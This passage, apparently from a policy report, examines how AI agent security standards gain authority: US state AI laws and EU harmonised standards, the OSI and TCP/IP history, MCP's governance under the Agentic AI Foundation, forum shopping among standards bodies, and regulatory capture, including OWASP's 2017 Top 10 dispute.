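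The safe harbour may give companies only a small incentive to meet the framework. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $4 million in damages, and a 50% chance that the safe harbour would defeat the claim. The protection is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $40,000 a year. If meeting the framework costs $200,000 a year, the company would need other reasons to do it. A large hospital group with much more at stake might find the defence alone worth the cost.

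Several states have tried something similar for AI, naming NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado passed the most ambitious law in 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations using AI for important decisions about consumers had to take reasonable care, and could show this with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework.

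Colorado's AI Act never took effect. A federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, during a lawsuit involving Elon Musk's xAI and the US Department of Justice, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The legislature then voted 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate to replace it. The replacement drops the risk programmes aligned with NIST or ISO, as LawFuel reports, and the affirmative defences, according to SHB's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Supporters wanted simpler duties, while the privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state had removed important safety and testing requirements. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

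| State law | Role of NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Evidence of reasonable care | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Similar to Colorado's | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Part of a defence | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure must consider such a framework | Enacted in April 2025 |

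The Texas defence is narrow. A company qualifies if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law mostly prohibits harmful uses, such as deliberately encouraging people to hurt themselves, so it gives companies little reason to secure an agent against attackers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it doesn't name a particular standard.

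### The European route

Article 40 of the AI Act grants high-risk systems that meet a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A manufacturer may prove compliance without following the standard, but this usually costs more and carries more risk.

A standard becomes harmonised in several steps:

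1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, setting out the topics and a deadline.
2. A technical committee writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on it. A second vote normally follows, though in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed AI standards that pass the first vote to skip the second.
4. The Commission checks whether the text covers the legal requirements.
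5. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

The last two steps matter in practice. In January 2025 the Commission listed EN 18031, a set of security standards for internet-connected radio equipment, but with restrictions. Under one of them, a product that lets its user operate it without a password loses the presumption of conformity, even though the standards bodies had accepted that option.

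For AI, the Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on ten topics, including cybersecurity, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026 without finished standards, so the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

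Even finished standards would cover agents unevenly. The AI Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so an agent that screens job applicants is likely to count as high-risk, while one that drafts replies to invoices usually isn't. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Prompt injection plausibly falls under that phrase, but the article doesn't mention an agent's tools, credentials or permissions. The Commission wrote its request for the standards 18 months before Anthropic released MCP. Private work on newer risks can still reach the draft standards through official partnerships like those mentioned in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*.

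ETSI has already finished its AI security standard, turning its technical specification TS 104 223 into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies must adopt a European Standard and withdraw conflicting national ones, but companies need not follow it. Following EN 304 223 also creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that law and has not listed ETSI's document in the Official Journal for it. The standard's influence so far comes from references such as the one in the Five Eyes guidance, and from the British government's voluntary code on which it is based.

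The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may affect agents sooner. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Most of the act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the act governs products, not how customers deploy them, so a customer who gives an email agent access to every mailbox in the office has no duties under it.

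### Incorporation by reference

A legislature or agency can also write a standard into law by naming it. US federal regulations that do this must identify a particular edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency amends the rule. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rule, which took effect in December 2024, incorporates Revision 2 of SP 800-171, although NIST had published Revision 3 seven months earlier. Fixing the edition lets contractors know exactly what they have to do, but the law can fall behind current security advice.

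Nevada, by contrast, has since 2010 required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with "the current version" of PCI DSS. This keeps the requirement up to date with new attacks, but it also lets the card companies' council change what the law requires without a vote in Nevada. In the early years, PCI DSS itself referred to the latest OWASP guide, so a decision by OWASP's volunteers could become a legal duty in Nevada.

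Both ways of citing an agent standard in law have serious drawbacks. MCP's specification changes so often that a law naming one edition could soon require an outdated design. A law naming whichever edition is current would let MCP's two lead maintainers decide what the law requires.

### Whether law creates authority

A shop that follows PCI DSS only to avoid a fine isn't deferring to it, but legal force could still build a standard's authority over time, as people trained on it come to take it for granted. Authority could also come first, with governments picking documents that people already respect.

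The record on agents fits the second explanation better. The Five Eyes agencies cited OWASP's list after it was already well known, and NIST's identity specialists recommended protocols that industry had been using for years. Colorado could test the first explanation. If companies there keep the NIST-based programmes they built for the old law, they have reasons beyond that law to value the framework, but if they abandon them, legal pressure was probably the main reason they used it. Contracts and other states' laws would complicate the comparison.

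The contest between Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) and TCP/IP is a better-documented test. In the 1970s, a company that bought IBM computers usually had to use IBM's networking, which worked poorly with other makers' machines. ISO began work on OSI in 1977 to give everyone a common alternative. Its committees divided networking into seven layers, from electrical signals to applications, and set out to standardise each one.

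Almost everyone with formal power supported OSI. European governments saw it as a way to weaken IBM's hold on the market, and in 1986 the European Community told public buyers to specify international networking standards in their larger orders. Major computer makers joined an American body set up to promote and test OSI products, and Digital Equipment Corporation rebuilt its networking system around OSI. Even in the United States, where the Defense Department had paid for TCP/IP, a committee of the National Research Council advised the department in 1985 to move towards OSI. In 1988 the federal government published GOSIP, a rule that required agencies to specify OSI when buying new network products from August 1990.

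OSI products disappointed buyers. Telephone companies wanted a network to set up a connection before sending data, while many computer scientists wanted it to send each packet independently. The committees standardised both methods, along with five classes of the protocol that manages delivery between computers, so two products could conform to OSI and still be unable to communicate. TCP/IP came with the version of Unix that many universities used, and anyone could read its specifications for free, while ISO charged for the OSI specifications.

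Agencies could also comply with GOSIP without using OSI. The rule required them to buy products with OSI capability, but they could leave the OSI software switched off and buy TCP/IP too. They could also apply for waivers. The number of computers on the internet rose from about 313,000 in October 1990 to more than 1.1 million two years later. In 1995 the government revised the rule to let agencies choose TCP/IP.

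The coordination model from earlier helps explain the result. Suppose government offices are 15% of all users and all obey a mandate to use standard A, while everyone else uses B. Even if A has the higher quality, 5 against 3, a private company gets 5 + 10 × 0.15 = 6.5 from A and 3 + 10 × 0.85 = 11.5 from B, so it stays with B. A government can move a market to a new standard this way only if it is a very large customer or persuades other users that they will all switch.

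Some parts of OSI proved useful. X.509, the format for the digital certificates that secure websites, began as part of OSI's directory system, and NIST's specialists now list it among the existing standards that agent identity can build on.

### A mandate that worked

TCP/IP itself got its start from a government mandate. In 1982 the Defense Department made it the standard for military networks and ordered every computer on ARPANET to drop the older protocol, NCP, by 1 January 1983. Some sites were slow to prepare, so during 1982 the network's managers switched NCP off for a day, and later for two days, to show that they would enforce the deadline. After the deadline, computers without TCP/IP could no longer use the network properly, and the remaining sites converted within months.

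The order succeeded where GOSIP failed because the department controlled the whole network, so nobody could stay on it and keep the old protocol. The department also checked what computers were running rather than what their owners had bought, and it had paid programmers to write working TCP/IP software before the deadline. ARPANET had only a few hundred computers, though, and its users depended on government money, so the same order might have failed on a larger commercial network.

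Governments were therefore on both sides of the contest, so its outcome doesn't show that mandates are useless. If an agency that wanted safer agents required suppliers to support a secure method of identifying them, some would ship the feature switched off, as happened with OSI. The agency would do better to refuse connections from agents that don't use the method, at least on systems it controls. The later federal order that agencies encrypt their websites also applied to what they actually ran.

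### Public power in private hands

Critics object that when a law refers to a standard, unelected people decide what the law requires. Those people may work for companies that gain from the rules. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Access is also a problem because ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so a small company might have to pay to read a rule that affects it.

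Courts have partly answered the complaint about access. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four standards, mostly on toy safety, that campaigners had requested. A US appeals court ruled in 2023 that a non-profit could post standards that federal law incorporates. OWASP's and NIST's documents are free, so this part of the objection hardly applies to them.

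Defenders of the practice reply that officials keep the final decision because they choose which standard to cite, can specify the edition, and can withdraw the reference, as Colorado's legislature did. The Commission restricted EN 18031 when it disagreed with the text, and Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. Governments also lack enough specialists to write every technical rule themselves. Without private standards, they might produce worse rules or leave the law too vague for companies to tell whether they were complying.

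This reply is convincing when officials have the time and knowledge to review the text and companies have a realistic alternative to it. It is less convincing for Nevada's law, which accepts future versions unseen. It is also weaker in Europe than the formal rules suggest. The harmonised standard may be the only affordable way for a small manufacturer to prove compliance, and the EU changed the date of its own law when the standards bodies missed their deadline.

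## Backing by the companies that build agents

Developers began building on MCP without endorsement from any government or review by any standards body. One large AI company backed it from the start, and a second did within four months. Its history is the clearest evidence on whether platform companies can give a standard authority by backing it, and on who stays in control after a company gives its specification away.

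### How MCP became a de facto standard

A de facto standard becomes common through use, without a formal decision. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with most of what a developer needed to try it: software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code for building with the protocol), support in its Claude desktop app, and free servers for popular products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Block and Apollo had already built MCP into their systems, and four makers of programming tools, including Replit and Sourcegraph, were working to add it. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's quick growth partly to its openness from the start. Anyone, including Anthropic's competitors, could use it without paying or asking permission.

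A shared format saves more work as more companies use it. If ten companies make agents and a thousand make tools, connecting every agent to every tool separately takes 10,000 connectors. With a shared format, each company implements it once, which takes 1,010 implementations. But tool owners gain little if only one company's agents use the format, which is why OpenAI's support for MCP in March 2025 mattered so much. OpenAI could have published a rival protocol, but it would then have had to persuade tool owners to write a second server for each product. Adopting MCP gave it access to the existing servers. In the earlier coordination example, OpenAI's adoption corresponds to the point when everyone raises their estimate of one standard's future share.

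Leaving MCP then took a lot of work. Suppose a company has written MCP servers for 40 internal systems and spent two days on each. Moving to another protocol would take 80 working days, and the new servers would be useless to any agent that supports only MCP. A rival protocol would have to be enough of an improvement to justify the switch for many companies at about the same time.

Anthropic could still change MCP to suit its own products, which gave rivals who depended on it a reason to worry. Donating a standard to a foundation reduces that risk. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, its format for giving coding agents instructions, on the same day that Anthropic donated MCP, and said one benefit was that no single company would control the format's direction. By then, MCP had been public for 13 months, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code already supported it.

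In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's board and works for AWS, credits the foundation's neutral governance with making it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to develop MCP Apps together. The two companies released this extension, which lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation, on 26 January 2026. The release came only seven weeks after the donation and built on two earlier projects, and OpenAI had already supported MCP for nine months, so the companies might well have developed it without the foundation.

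Published figures for MCP's size measure quite different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 servers | December 2025 | Servers the project considers active |
| 97 million downloads a month | December 2025 | Copies of the SDKs |
| Over 70,000 servers | February 2026 | Potential servers that a researcher found |
| Over 170,000 tools | Early 2026 | Individual functions, several of which one server can offer |

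The first two figures come from the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog, and the others from a study by Merlin Stein that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Stein counted potential servers and the project counted active ones, so the sevenfold difference between their counts does not mean that the number of servers grew that much in two months. Downloads overstate the number of developers, since automated systems often download a new copy each time they rebuild a program. Even the lowest figure is large for a protocol just over a year old.

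### Who controls MCP

The donation changed MCP's legal home but not its leadership. The project had adopted its first formal governance model in July 2025, in a post on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. The Model Context Protocol proposal for that model states that the hierarchy it describes was "effectively how the project decisions are made today", and that without formal rules the community might split and produce incompatible versions.

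Under the current hierarchy, anyone can contribute, and maintainers look after particular parts, such as one SDK. Six core maintainers steer the specification. They meet every two weeks to vote on proposals and can overrule maintainers by majority. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The Model Context Protocol proposal that defined these roles in detail reserves the lead maintainer posts, which are held for life, for the project's founders. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor.

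Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, these posts belong to individuals and no company has a reserved seat. The core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, so Anthropic's staff do not run the project alone. But Bucknall and colleagues found that all of MCP's leaders worked for the eight companies in the foundation's top tier. The project has some protection against domination by one employer, because a contributor needs two sponsors from different organisations to become a member. However, a core or lead maintainer can also sponsor someone alone.

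Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose a change to its governance rules, and the change needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP. At least four of the six ordinary core maintainers would have to agree, whether or not the lead maintainers' votes count towards the two-thirds. The lead maintainers could replace core maintainers who resisted, so approval by LF Projects is the more independent check. Because nobody else can propose a change, the lead maintainers can also block any reform of the rules that the community wants.

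The Agentic AI Foundation has separate rules, and its paying members do not vote on MCP's specification. Its governing board controls the budget, oversees outreach and reviews new projects. The eight top-tier (platinum) companies hold one board seat each, and the next tier (gold) shares one. A technical committee sets requirements for projects and reviews proposals. It consists of one representative from each platinum member. The foundation's committee list shows a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the chair is also one of MCP's lead maintainers, and the co-chair is one of its core maintainers.

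The Agentic AI Foundation price list from October 2026 sets dues at $350,000 for platinum members and $200,000 for gold members that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000 depending on size, and approved non-profits, universities and public bodies join free as associates. The list marks platinum membership as unavailable because all eight places are taken. The foundation named 18 gold members in its launch announcement, Nalley named another 18 in February, and seven more joined in October. If none has left, these 43 companies owe $8.6 million at list prices and share one of the board's nine seats. The eight platinum members owe $2.8 million and hold the other eight seats, though they have also contributed projects and staff.

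For its first three years, the charter gives extra power to platinum members that have donated projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify them as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Each of the three can veto a charter amendment, a new policy, a higher cap on platinum membership or the admission of another project. If the period began at the foundation's launch, it ends in December 2028.

Two other Linux Foundation funds are closer comparisons than the IETF. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

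| | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP | CNCF and Kubernetes | PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier companies | One board seat each, with a cap of eight companies | One board seat each, no cap | One board seat each, no cap | No company seats |
| Gold members | One seat in total | One seat per five members, up to three | One seat per three members | No tiers |
| Silver members | None | One seat per ten members, up to three | One seat per ten members, up to three | No tiers |
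| Leaders of the technical work | Two lead maintainers, for life | Seven people elected by contributors for two years | A lead maintainer | Mostly two-year terms, filled by a randomly drawn committee |
| Early removal of those leaders | No procedure open to the community | Regular elections | Supermajority of core maintainers | Petition and recall committee |

PyTorch's formula would give 43 gold members 14 seats, while the CNCF's would give them three. The CNCF also lists neutrality as a value in its charter, rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, and has a separate board for companies that use its technology without selling it. Bucknall and colleagues found no values section in the Agentic AI Foundation's charter and no policy on conflicts of interest.

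Nalley presents the foundation as a way to keep important technology from coming under "the proprietary control of a few companies". The technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, and the working groups are open to members at every level. Nalley also points out that 97 companies joined as soon as they could, which is evidence that the rules didn't put companies off. But a small company paying $5,000 may have wanted early information and a logo on the website more than a vote.

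The distribution of control had not changed by December 2026, although much else had. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, up from 146 in February. The new associates included NIST, which has no vote. Silver members had gained the right to chair working groups, which Nalley had said in February was reserved for the top two tiers. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that the new projects came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba. At least six of the foundation's ten projects started at platinum members.

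The cap of eight was still in force in October, and on 3 December MCP's rules still gave the lead maintainers their vetoes and the sole right to propose amendments. The late November version of the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder allows the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long absence after "appropriate review", but it doesn't specify who would review a lead maintainer. Lead maintainers are appointed for life but can step down, as MCP's co-inventor Justin Spahr-Summers already has.

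### The case for and against concentrated control

A small group can keep a specification coherent. The OSI committees put two incompatible methods into one standard because each method had supporters, whereas a leader with a veto could have picked one. MCP's designers say they limit the number of core maintainers to keep the specification coherent, and they plan to handle growth by delegating work instead of enlarging the group.

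Concentrated control may also help with security. A lead maintainer can act alone where core maintainers need several approvals, so an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for a meeting. Web encryption is a precedent. The technical pieces existed by 2000, but Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still didn't use encryption by default in 2017. It finally became common partly because browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites. A few browser makers could add these warnings without the agreement of millions of website owners, many of whom would have preferred to avoid the expense of encryption.

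But leaders who can impose a security measure can also refuse one. Bucknall and colleagues say that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' models, block features that would help competitors, or reject security work that their employers don't want. They do not claim that any of this has happened, but they are concerned that the community would have no remedy if it did, and that none of the arrangements has an end date except the foundation's three-year period.

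PyTorch and Kubernetes weaken the argument for lifetime posts. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a supermajority of core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes holds elections, and MCP's contributor roles follow the Kubernetes model. Fast and coherent decisions require someone with the power to decide, but a removable leader could decide just as quickly. The possibility of removal might make a leader more cautious about unpopular security changes, though requiring a large majority for removal would reduce that risk.

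Defenders can reply that nobody has to accept bad leadership, because MCP's licence lets anyone fork the project, which means copying the specification and code and developing them separately. The threat of a fork does limit what the leaders of many open-source projects can do, because their contributors would leave.

Bucknall and colleagues consider a fork of MCP possible in theory but probably infeasible. A new protocol would begin with almost no compatible agents or tools, and most of the companies large enough to support it already back MCP through the foundation. Forking is a more practical way to fix poor code than to fix a poor protocol. A developer who dislikes how an official SDK handles errors can publish a modified version that still exchanges ordinary MCP messages, so its users remain compatible with other MCP software. A fork that changes the messages themselves cuts its users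 off from everyone else.

It also helps only people who can write or choose software, which leaves out most people whose data is handled by agents. This would matter less for a minor programming tool, but people normally expect some say over infrastructure they cannot avoid.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

A dispute that OX Security began in April 2026 shows what control of a specification can mean in practice. It concerned how applications launch MCP servers on a user's machine. The two sides largely agreed about how the software behaved but disagreed about who was responsible for that behavior.

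OX Security, which sells security software, considered the behaviour a flaw in MCP's design. It argued that a single change to the protocol could protect every server, whereas thousands of application developers would never all add their own safeguards. Anthropic considered the behaviour intended and held those developers responsible for adding safeguards.

Each position is defensible. All software has to trust something, and a protocol that tried to protect users from every careless application would be slow and restrictive. Yet insecure defaults tend to persist, because the developers who most need to change them are often the least aware of the danger. Treating the behaviour as a flaw would require MCP's maintainers to redesign part of the protocol and existing servers to adapt. Treating it as intended leaves application developers to add safeguards, and users bear the losses where developers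 don't. Both companies had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic would have had to help with a redesign and OX Security gains attention and customers from serious findings.

The outcome depended on who had the authority to decide. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an update to MCP's security policy then clarified Anthropic's position. A security policy sets out which reports the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities, so the update affects future reports as well as this one. MCP had belonged to the foundation for four months by then, but the response that Bucknall and colleagues describe still came from Anthropic. That may only be because OX Security had contacted Anthropic.

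Someone who thinks the policy is wrong can submit a formal proposal to change the specification. It needs a sponsor from within the project and then the core maintainers' approval, and a lead maintainer can veto it. At the IETF, the same person could make a series of appeals, the last of them to a body that hadn't made the original decision. An appeal might well have reached the same result, because Anthropic's argument is serious and the proposed fix would have disrupted many existing servers. But the critics would have had an answer from someone other than the designers.

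The episode is also better evidence of authority than the download figures. Application developers who agree with OX Security can add safeguards. Any who leave them out because the official policy doesn't treat the behaviour as a flaw are deferring to MCP's maintainers on security, though nobody has counted how many developers do this.

### Votes in the Coalition for Secure AI

The same companies have agreed to a more equal arrangement in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Sponsoring organisations fund it in two tiers, Premier and General. Zenity, a General Sponsor that sells security for AI agents, counts more than 45 sponsors. Each sponsor appoints one voting representative to the governing board, and both tiers have an equal vote on which documents become official. Google therefore has about 2% of the votes, compared with 11% on the Agentic AI Foundation's board.

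Companies have influence beyond their formal votes. CoSAI's board has co-chairs from Google and Cisco, and a large sponsor can assign more staff to drafting. People who don't pay can join the technical work, read drafts and send comments, but only sponsors vote on the final text. Zenity argues that this system produces broad consensus and prevents any single company from imposing its preferences. The claim of broad consensus is the less convincing of the two, because sponsors have equal votes but the customers and members of the public who use agents have none.

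CoSAI can share votes widely partly because less depends on them than on decisions about MCP. It has published a paper that sorts nearly 40 threats to MCP into 12 categories, but it has no power to change MCP. A company that loses a vote at CoSAI may have to live with advice it dislikes, which is less disruptive than the product rewrites it may face if it loses an argument over MCP.

### Forum shopping

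Companies with a new specification can choose which standards body to take it to, and they have reason to prefer one that will treat them well. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor owns a technology whose quality users cannot judge. A standards body, or certifier, examines it and decides whether to endorse it. Some certifiers care more about users and others more about sponsors. Users know this, so an endorsement from a certifier that is very friendly to sponsors does little to reassure them. The sponsor therefore picks the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

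A simplified version shows how the choice depends on the proposal. Suppose adopting a protocol costs users 10. They can see some of its benefits, such as convenience, but not its hidden quality, which includes security and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The sponsor doesn't know the hidden quality either. Three certifiers are available. The lenient one endorses any proposal whose hidden quality is at least 2, the moderate one requires 5, and the strict one requires 8.

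If a certifier's threshold is *t*, the average hidden quality of the proposals it endorses is (*t* + 10)/2. Users adopt an endorsed proposal when its visible benefit *v* plus this average is at least 10:

*v* + (*t* + 10)/2 ≥ 10, so *t* ≥ 10 − 2*v*.

| Visible benefit | Lowest threshold users accept | Sponsor's choice | Chance of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No certifier needed | Not applicable |
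| 4 | 2 | Lenient | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | Moderate | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | Strict | 20% |

Weaker proposals need tougher certifiers. A sponsor whose proposal has a visible benefit of 2 would prefer the lenient certifier, but users would value the endorsed proposal at only 2 + 6 = 8 and refuse it. A sponsor whose proposal has a visible benefit of 4 has no reason to risk a stricter test. Users' decisions are sensible on average, but half of the proposals with a visible benefit of 4 that the lenient certifier endorses have a hidden quality below 6, and users would reject those if they could see that quality.

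Sponsors can also make concessions, such as licensing their patents for free. In the example, a concession worth 1 to users lowers the threshold they require by 2. A sponsor with a weak proposal may need both a tougher certifier and larger concessions, so in the model, the two tend to occur together.

Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this prediction in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), using the rules of about 60 standards bodies. As the model predicts, bodies oriented towards sponsors required fewer concessions from them. These bodies also tended to have higher-quality standards, which fits the idea that strong proposals don't need a strict certifier. The link between concessions and friendliness to users was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from. These are correlations among bodies' policies, so they don't prove why any particular sponsor chose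 the body it did.

The model fits MCP fairly well. By December 2025 the protocol was so visibly useful that it hardly needed an endorsement, and Anthropic placed it in a foundation that left the existing leaders in charge. One of the proposals sent to the IETF, a draft on agent identity, came from a few individuals who had no product like ChatGPT or Claude to attract users and could expect many objections. Two cases can't confirm the prediction, though. Anthropic may have cared more about speed or the Linux Foundation's experience with software projects, and the model includes neither factor.

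Agent standards also depart from Lerner and Tirole's model in at least two ways. First, sponsors in the model choose among certifiers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Block and their partners founded a new one. Users have reason to be suspicious of an endorsement from a body that the sponsor helped create, but the new body carries the Linux Foundation's name, and Nalley attributes part of the interest in it to the trust the Linux Foundation has built over two decades. Users who rely on that name may think the new body is stricter than it is. Second, the same forum can be more favorable to one sponsor than to another. Alibaba's project needed approval from a committee that Anthropic's representative chairs and on which Alibaba's American competitors have seats but Alibaba has none.

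More worryingly, network effects reduce a popular protocol's need for outside checking, because each new user adds to its visible benefit. In the example, a protocol that starts with a visible benefit of 2 has to go through the strict certifier. If its popularity raises that benefit to 5, users will adopt it without any certifier, even though its hidden quality is as uncertain as before. Sponsors therefore have the least reason to submit to a demanding security review when a failure would affect the most people. Large customers could restore that reason by refusing to connect agents to protocols that haven't passed an independent review. In the model, this has the same effect as making those protocols harder to adopt.

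## Capture by companies with security products to sell

Companies that build agents usually benefit from lenient standards, but security vendors, which sell products and services to protect AI systems, can benefit from strict ones if customers can comply by buying something. Standards bodies depend on vendors' help because vendors employ many of the people who know most about attacks on agents. The worry is that vendors will capture the standards, meaning steer them away from their public purpose and towards the vendors' own interests.

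### A strict test for capture

People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, according to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They ask anyone who makes the claim to show three things:

1. **A public interest.** The accuser has to say what the rule should achieve for the public, in terms specific enough for someone else to dispute.
2. **A shift.** The policy has to have moved away from that goal and towards the special interest.
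3. **Action and intent.** The interested party has to have pushed for the shift knowingly, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third requirement rules out the common inference that whoever profits from a rule must have arranged it. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article shaped modern capture theory, recommended deducing a policy's true purpose from its effects. Roger Noll, another economist, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. A fire code that requires sprinklers enriches sprinkler makers even if they had no part in writing it. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce rules that favour one group.

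Even a revealing document may not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission, predicting that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it shows what one lawyer expected the commission to do, not what it did.

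They accept that their test may miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. Under weak capture, special interests have made the rule worse, but it still does more good than harm. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer. A risk list with nine sound entries and one self-serving entry would be weakly captured at most, and the sensible response would be to correct that entry and keep using the list.

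The test needs some adjustment for voluntary standards. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes a legislature has passed. A risk list is not based on a statute, but the body that issues it usually publishes a purpose, and critics can hold the body to that purpose.

### Influence that falls short of capture

If a vendor's engineer persuades a working group with a sound argument that every agent needs its own credentials, the group has benefited from expertise, even though the engineer's employer sells credential software. Ordinary lobbying can also lead to a good result. When Okta asked NIST to give agents digital identities, it did so in its own name, and NIST could weigh the request against others.

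Dependence on industry for information is harder to judge. It makes capture easier but isn't itself capture. Standards writers may know about recent attacks only from vendors' reports, and can adopt the vendors' view of the problem even if nobody has misled them. The agent-security vendor Zenity describes data from its customers' systems as the "empirical foundation" for some of the work it plans to do at CoSAI. Outsiders can't easily check such data or see what the company left out.

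The most detailed study of how AI companies influence policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). In early 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and asked which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering attention towards some problems, measures or default standards |
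| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, events and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or promoting particular research and researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Using technical or social prestige to win deference |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through news coverage |

Agenda-setting is probably the main way companies could capture a risk list, because whoever drafts the categories influences what readers count as a risk. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than their critics. Another suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

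Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so people would dispute even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The study records the impressions of a small group, and it concerns government policy more than technical standards.

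Later work looks more closely at causes and remedies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and industry knows more than lawmakers. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, so public demand for protection can give those companies a chance to influence the rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, classifies the mechanisms of capture and draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including campaigners' calls for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. Agent security also has fast innovation and a knowledge gap, but its vendors include many competing start-ups, which may expose one another's self-serving proposals.

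### The OWASP dispute of 2017

A competitor did that in the best-known dispute over a security list. Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers had led OWASP's Top 10 of web security flaws since it began in 2003. In spring 2017 they published a draft of a new edition with two new entries. One concerned poorly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. The other, A7, was "insufficient attack protection", which called for applications to detect and respond to attacks. A7 described a missing defence, while most entries described a mistake in an application, such as letting an attacker insert database commands.

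Williams was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold runtime application self-protection (RASP), software that works inside an application to detect and block attacks. Johansson's *OWASP Top 10 2017* summarises the critics' complaint that the new entries amounted to "failure to buy a tool" and came from a vendor that both set the standard and sold that type of tool. Other critics disliked that the list mixed flaws with missing defences, or questioned the data. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* mentions accusations on Twitter of corruption and nepotism.

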